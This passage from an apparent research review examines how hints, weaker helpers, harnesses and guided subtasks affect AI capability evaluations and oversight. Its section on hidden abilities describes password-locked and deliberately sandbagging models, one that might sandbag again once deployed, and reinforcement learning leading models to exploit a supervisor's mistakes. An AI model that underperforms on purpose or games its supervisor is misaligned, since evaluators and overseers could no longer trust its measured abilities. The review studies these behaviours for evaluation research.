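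The ceiling in weak-to-strong experiments is also only an estimate. On 40 problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, one of Yuan and colleagues' students scored 62.5%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning, which served as the ceiling, scored 57.5%. The student therefore recovered 116.67% of the gap, beating the ceiling by two answers. Better training could raise that ceiling, but it would still be a score the student reaches without help.

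### When a weaker model joins a stronger model's reasoning

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which one model helps another by writing text, as in hint experiments, but the helper is the weaker model, as in weak-to-strong supervision. Training starts with two copies of a small model, which take turns adding to one chain of thought. One copy, the helper, learns by reinforcement learning. The other stays fixed and gives the final answer. The helper's reward depends on whether that answer is correct, so it learns to write text that another model can use. A stronger model then replaces the fixed copy, with no further training of either model.

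The smaller experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the helper and Qwen3-4B as the receiver. The receiver first wrote up to 128 tokens, and the models then alternated in pieces of up to 256 tokens. The table gives Qwen3-4B's percentage accuracy on 128 mathematics questions and 128 logical reasoning questions, with one attempt at each.

| Helper | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
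| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained to help a partner | 96.1 | 82.8 |

Training the helper mostly kept it from harming Qwen3-4B's results. With the trained helper, Qwen3-4B got one fewer mathematics question right than it did alone and two more reasoning questions, differences that could easily be chance. With the untrained helper, it got five fewer mathematics questions right. With the version trained to solve problems alone, it got nine fewer right, even though that training had raised the helper's own mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8%.

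The test left little room for improvement in mathematics, since Qwen3-4B missed only four questions without help. Liang and colleagues also used these questions, with a smaller receiver, to choose which version of the trained helper to keep, which may make that helper look slightly better than it is.

In one example, the corners of an octagon divide each side of a 27 cm square into thirds, and the task is to find the octagon's area. Working alone, Qwen3-4B answered 526.5 cm². In the joint attempt, it had just raised the possibility that some triangles had sides of 9 cm when the helper suggested cutting off each corner of the square. Qwen3-4B then subtracted four triangles of 40.5 cm² each from 729 cm² and got the correct answer, 567 cm². Its reasoning already contained part of the idea before the hint, so the helper seems to have redirected that reasoning more than it supplied new information.

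The helper could also mislead the receiver. In a programming task, Qwen3-4B, working alone, wrote a correct program for spelling out numbers. In the joint attempt, the helper wrote a misaligned list of the words for tens, and the receiver's program turned 99 into "eighty-nine".

Li and Goyal found in both coding and mathematics that greater ability does not reliably protect a receiver from misleading text. QwQ-32B had the highest coding average but recovered from only 47.9% of interruptions, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. These interruptions contained reasoning about another question, and a weak helper's plausible mistake could be even harder to notice.

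Liang and colleagues then moved to much larger models and to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The helper was Inkling-Small and the receiver was Inkling, both from Thinking Machines Lab. The researchers used 96 development tasks from the benchmark's public training set, with three attempts at each.

Inkling's best score across four levels of reasoning effort was 78.1% alone and 81.6% with the trained helper. The difference is ten correct attempts out of 288, and it could be due to chance because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Using both models cost an estimated 1.42 to 1.82 times as much as using Inkling alone at the same effort.

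In an earlier test with one attempt per task, a helper about halfway through its training improved the results of Inkling-Small, the model it had practised with, but barely helped the stronger Inkling. Inkling-Small's score rose from 58 to 68 of the 96 tasks. Inkling solved 72 alone, 64 with an untrained helper and 73 with the partly trained one.

The same helper appeared to help models from other companies much more. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 improved by 11.5 points. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra improved by 17.7 points in its medium reasoning mode and 5.2 points in its full mode.

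However, these comparisons favoured the joint method. When the joint reasoning reached its length limit, the software ended it and prompted the receiver for a final answer. A model working alone got no such prompt, so if it ran out of tokens before answering, it had no answer to grade. The gains may therefore come partly from the forced answers. Forcing the solo model to answer at the same limit would make the comparison fairer, and testing an untrained helper would show how much the training contributed.

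### A small hint writer with a strong teacher

*HintMR* provides better evidence that a small model can write useful hints, though that model learned to write them from a much stronger one. GPT-5.2 used the full solutions to 101 olympiad-style problems to write step-by-step hints, which people checked and rewrote. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was then trained on these hints. At test time it wrote hints without seeing a solution, and a receiver worked through them one by one.

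The small hint writer solved 29 of 75 olympiad-style test problems and 45 of 74 problems from MATH-500, so the abstract's claim that it can't solve the problems alone is an overstatement. It was still weaker than most of its receivers on the olympiad-style problems. The table shows how many of the 75 each receiver solved.

| Receiver | No hints | Untrained hint writer | Trained hint writer | GPT-5.2 |
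|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35 | 27 | 44 | 59 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 33 | 32 | 45 | 52 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 32 | 20 | 34 | 51 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16 | 16 | 22 | 25 |

Hints from the untrained model helped none of the receivers and seriously harmed two, much like the untrained helpers in Allspark. With hints from the trained model, all four receivers did better than they had alone. Working in several steps can't explain this improvement, because the receivers used the untrained model's hints in the same way.

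R1-Qwen-7B's result is the most interesting because the hint writer began as a copy of that model. Its 12 additional solutions probably owe little to broad mathematical knowledge it lacked, since the two models differ only by the training on hints. This supports the view that the receiver had some unused ability. But the hint writer learned what a useful hint looks like from GPT-5.2 and human editors, who worked from full solutions.

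GPT-5.2 also used reference solutions to write its own hints at test time, except on AIME 2025, where it had only the final answers. The last column of the table therefore shows what a strong model can do when given the solution or final answer, which a supervisor facing an unsolved problem would not have.

The model that wrote the hints sometimes did better when it used them itself. Over eight runs on 29 problems from AIME 2024, its average accuracy rose from 18.10% to 29.31%. On 15 problems from AIME 2025, it fell from 9.17% to zero. The improvement on AIME 2024 can't have come from another model's knowledge, but the result on AIME 2025 shows that such hints can be unreliable.

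### People supervising more capable systems

In Jain and Shridhar's 2023 experiment, first steps from people raised LLaMA2-70B's accuracy from 58.90% to 67.55%, almost exactly as much as GPT-4's did. This shows that people can guide a model on school arithmetic, which they understand well. A person supervising a superhuman system would be more like LLaMA2-70B when it gave hints to Phi-3-mini and apparently made that model perform worse.

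The earlier formula for the gain from a hint, (h − a)(r − s), shows why. Suppose a system starts 90% of problems well and a person would start 80% of them well. The system finishes correctly after 90% of good starts and 10% of bad ones. It is 82% accurate alone, but only 74% accurate if it always has to use the person's first step. GPT-4 succeeded as a helper because its first steps were better than the receivers' own, so its success is not evidence that a weaker supervisor would be good enough.

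A less capable person could still help if they made different mistakes from the system. If they stepped in only on the 10% of problems that the system starts badly, and started half of those well, accuracy would rise to 86%. But they would need to know when to step in, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

Weak-to-strong supervision is more relevant to this situation because the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. It tests whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from flawed judgements and then use it without help. However, the doubts about models copying human mistakes and the poor results on preferences still apply.

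Allspark is the closest of these experiments to a person commenting on a stronger system's reasoning as it works. An untrained weak helper did harm, so an overseer can't assume that well-meant comments are harmless. The trained helper avoided most of this harm, but its training relied on known correct answers, as HintMR's relied on known solutions. Neither kind of training would be possible directly on tasks that nobody can check, so overseers would have to practise on tasks with known answers and hope the skill carried over. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the skill carries over, because they trained and tested their helpers on the same kinds of problem.

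These experiments also measure only whether the final answer is correct. Li and Goyal suggest that a human overseer could steer a model's reasoning away from something unsafe. For this to work, the model would have to follow the overseer even when it would otherwise have done something else. A model that readily follows inserted text might be easier to steer, but it would also be easier for someone else to mislead.

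Hints from a stronger model could also improve the supervisor. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as complementary to scalable oversight, in which a weak supervisor works with the strong model to produce better supervision. For example, LLaMA2-70B could write the first step of each solution, LLaMA2-7B could finish it, and LLaMA2-70B could then train on the resulting answers. LLaMA2-7B's answers would be right nearly twice as often as without hints, but about 80% would still be wrong. Some errors would come from LLaMA2-70B's own first steps, and training on those answers could reinforce the mistakes the supervisor was supposed to catch.

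## What a score obtained with hints says in a capability evaluation

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says the aim is to find out whether a model is approaching a level of ability that would make severe harm possible. A test may miss this if it brings out too little of what the model can do. When AISI raised the budget for simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill.

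*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For example, an evaluator testing translation from French may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. First-step hints can resemble either prompt. Telling a model that 1 + 1 = 2 in the toothpaste problem is like telling it to imitate a translator, while giving it the key identity for the 1989 AIME problem is closer to giving it the dictionary.

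An evaluator might want to know how well a model performs alone or with a stated kind of help, or how well it could perform after modest training. A score obtained with hints directly supports only a claim about performance with that kind of hint. A bad hint can lower the score, so it isn't an upper limit on unaided performance.

The only way to find out what a model would do after training is to train it. Practice with hints carried over to unaided problems in POPE but hardly at all in the Survo puzzles. The result also depends on what the training contains. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that demonstrations with enough extra information can produce behaviour the original model rarely or never showed.

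A hinted score also measures how well a model does when it gets help without having to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4 to 24% when some of it was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it.

### Counting help in bits

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a test that counts the help an agent receives against its score. Its tasks, which include setting up an email account and installing a language model, each have several milestones. In UK Government BEIS's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public implementation of the test, an agent gets expert help only on milestones it has failed in all ten unaided runs.

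At each step the agent proposes 16 possible actions, and the software sorts them from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. If that is action number i, the help costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The total converts into an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding alone:

estimated chance = 2^(−total bits).

Suppose the expert picks the first, third, first and second actions in a four-step task. These choices contribute 1, 3.58, 1 and 2.58 bits, for a total of 8.17, so the estimated chance is 1 in 288. Multiplying the probabilities that the formula assigns to those choices in advance (1/2, 1/12, 1/2 and 1/6) gives the same number.

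In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked such estimates on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete without help. They also checked a method that starts the agent at each milestone in turn and multiplies its success rates. The table gives results for five of the tasks as percentages.

| Task | Actual success rate | Estimate from milestones | Estimate from expert bits |
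|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly doubling a number | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Following puzzles through folders | 79 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Writing scripts about the Collatz sequence | 76 | 66.6 | 13.8 |
| Modifying a simple program | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The expert-bits estimates are far too low, and they rank the doubling task below the program task, which agents almost always failed. This happens because every step adds at least one bit, even if nearly any action would work. Doubling a number has eight milestones, and eight bits give an estimate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues used only three expert-guided runs per task, but more runs would not remove that minimum. The number of bits may still be useful for comparing two agents on the same task, as long as nobody reads it as a probability.

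Expert bits have one advantage over first-step hints, which is that the expert can only choose among actions the agent proposed, so the agent must be able to produce every step. A hint study could similarly estimate a hint's value in bits by counting how often the receiver's own attempts contain the helper's step. If one attempt in 50 contains it, the hint is worth about 5.6 bits. If none of 1,000 attempts do, it is probably worth more than 8 bits.

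The milestone method shares a weakness with hints, in that the agent may start from work it didn't do. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what an evaluator can conclude if every run from every milestone fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, ten failures at each of four milestones allow the evaluator to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempted steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempted steps. Both conclusions assume that the agent does no better from a state it reached itself than from a prepared one, and the test doesn't check this.

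### Guided subtasks in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) measures help more simply. It uses 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which the goal is to find a secret string called a flag, and adds a series of questions leading to each flag. An agent attempts each task without the questions and, separately, with them. The guided score counts only whether the agent finds the flag, so it can be compared directly with the unguided score. A third score is the share of the questions the agent answers correctly.

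In one task, the agent must get past a login page that requires one-time passwords. The questions ask which file reveals the username and password, which file contains the flaw, which operator causes it, what type of value exploits it and, finally, what the flag is. GPT-4o got the second question wrong, but the third question names the file, so GPT-4o could continue. It found the flag, scoring 1 for guided performance and 4/5 for the questions. The guided success therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o could have located the flaw.

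| Model | Tasks solved alone, of 40 | Tasks solved with guidance | Questions answered, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15.2 |

Each model had one attempt, so a difference of one or two tasks means little. Guidance also changed the action budget from 15 in total to 5 per question. A task with five questions therefore allowed 25 actions, but only 5 for the last stage. This change could raise a guided score by allowing more work overall, or lower it by cutting off a long final step. The o1-preview model answered the most questions, yet guidance didn't increase the number of flags it found. This resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that models can solve the parts of a problem but not the whole.

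Failure with guidance can be more informative than success. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the attack even when the questions pointed to the right technique. This is fairly strong evidence that these models, with these budgets, lacked more than the knowledge of which technique to use.

Some current evaluations measure how far a model gets without help. AISI counts the steps a model completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a benchmark in which the model must reach a security goal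 on a real system without being told where to look or how to attack. Once models can finish tasks like these alone, scores obtained with hints matter mainly for the tasks they still can't finish that way.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

When a hint improves an ordinary small model's answers, nobody knows how much ability the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to hide an ability, so that it answers well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The score with the password measures how much ability there is to recover, so a method that scores lower has failed to recover all of it.

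Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own accuracy but often left them far below their accuracy with the password. An evaluator who had only those demonstrations would have underestimated the models.

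Roger, one of the researchers, reports that a locked model improved after 200 training steps on just two answers from a weak model that performed poorly. Those answers can't have taught it much, so the training presumably disrupted the lock. A hint might likewise help for reasons that have little to do with its content.

In a later study, *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover by adding circuit breaking, which also changes the model's internal representations when the password is absent. Prompting could still recover the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them on programming tasks. A model that fails with every prompt and hint may therefore still have the ability.

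*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 locked models with four kinds of lock, including one made by reinforcement learning and one that is just an instruction to answer badly. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), supplying the opening words of a locked model's response partly recovered its hidden ability. This is the closest parallel to a first-step hint, but the improvement there reflects an ability that researchers know the model had.

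*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combines this approach with weak-to-strong supervision. The researchers trained a capable model to sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) on mathematics, science and programming, then tried to recover its performance using only weaker models as supervisors. Fine-tuning on solutions from a moderately weaker supervisor was nearly enough to recover it. With a much weaker supervisor, they also needed reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes instead of doing better work. The method also depended on the model not being able to tell training from deployment, because a model that could might perform well in training and sandbag again later.

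Abilities hidden by artificial locks may be easier to recover than abilities hidden for other reasons. In a small-scale test by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Knowing which models have hidden abilities also helps, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that success with this knowledge is weak evidence that a method would work without it.

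A good experiment on hints would compare a locked model with the weaker model it imitates. The two score about the same without hints, but only the locked model has the hidden ability. If first-step hints raised both scores equally, a gain from hints would not be evidence of latent ability. If the locked model gained much more, researchers would have some idea of what elicitation looks like in a hint experiment.

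### Whose ability a harness shows

A stronger model can also help a weaker one by writing a harness, which is software that chooses the weaker model's prompts, runs code and checks the format of its answers. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,900 questions about what people in short scenarios know, believe or want. The model that wrote the harness, usually a stronger one, had 195 questions with answers to work from. The best harness, written by GPT-5.5, raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

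In that run, however, ordinary code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In three other runs, they answered 98 to 100% of the questions this way, and accuracy was still 0.88 to 0.91. Those scores show that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 can write programs that solve the benchmarks, but they are almost no evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do.

Qian and colleagues argue that harnesses mainly recover latent competence, partly because gains were larger where the weaker model had more room to improve (a correlation of 0.75). But code that ignores the model would produce the same pattern. If a program always scores 90%, it adds 50 points to a model that scores 40% and 10 points to one that scores 80%.

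The better evidence comes from GPT-5.4-mini building harnesses for itself. These raised its accuracy by 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for harnesses built by other models. GPT-5.4-mini could evidently do much better than its unaided score without a stronger model's ideas, although it needed the 195 answers and a coding environment. The extra gain from other models' harnesses can't count as its own ability without further evidence. A simple check would be to replace GPT-5.4-mini in the harness with a much weaker model or random guesses. If the score hardly changes, most of it comes from the harness.

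All these scores can matter to someone assessing risk. If a harness is public, anyone can use the combined system, and it makes little difference which part supplies the capability. But in that case the evaluator should name the whole system when reporting the score.

### Controls for a hint study

The same kind of substitution works for first-step hints. Each control in the table changes one thing about the comparison.

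| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The receiver's own first step | Any opening line in this format would help |
| A step from a helper of the same strength | Any second model would do, so the helper's greater ability is irrelevant |
| An irrelevant step | The receiver benefits from extra text, whatever it contains |
| A wrong step | The receiver ignores the hint |
| The same step in different words | The gain depends on the helper's wording |
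| A leakage screen | The receiver copies the answer |
| Equal computing cost | More attempts by the receiver would help as much |
| Results split by unaided solve rate | The gain comes only from problems the receiver sometimes solves |

When the receiver is given its own step as a hint, that step should come from a separate attempt and shouldn't be selected for correctness. Continuing from such a step is the same as ordinary sampling, so in theory the average score shouldn't change. If the score does rise, the way the step was presented must have helped. Without hints, the receiver should get extra attempts that use as much compute as the helper did. A majority vote should choose the answer, because picking the best attempt would require knowing the solution.

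Here are invented results for 400 problems. The receiver had already attempted each problem 200 times, and had solved half of the problems at least once and the other half never. The figures are percentages, averaged over enough new attempts that chance hardly affects them.

| Condition | All problems | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Strong helper's step | 40 | 64 | 16 |
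| Strong helper's step, leaks removed | 34 | 60 | 8 |
| The same, reworded | 33 | 59 | 7 |
| Receiver's own first step | 23 | 46 | 0 |
| Same-strength helper's step | 27 | 52 | 2 |
| Irrelevant step | 22 | 44 | 0 |
| Wrong step | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| No hint, majority vote at equal cost | 26 | 52 | 0 |

The hint doubles the receiver's accuracy, but the controls show that this is not enough to conclude that half of its ability had been hidden. Removing leaked answers cuts the gain from 20 points to 14, while rewording makes almost no difference. The receiver's own step and the irrelevant one add 2 or 3 points, so a little of the gain comes from having any opening line. The wrong step nearly halves accuracy, which shows that the receiver follows what it is given.

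The majority vote changes the conclusion most. On problems the receiver sometimes solves, the hint without leaks adds 20 points, but a majority vote over the receiver's own attempts adds 12, so much of the hint's gain was available without a helper. On problems the receiver never solved, the vote adds nothing and the strong helper's step adds 8 points. A helper only as strong as the receiver adds 2, so most of these successes probably depend on something the stronger helper knew.

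An evaluator could report that this receiver scores 20% in one attempt, 26% with a majority vote, and 34% with a first step from this helper.
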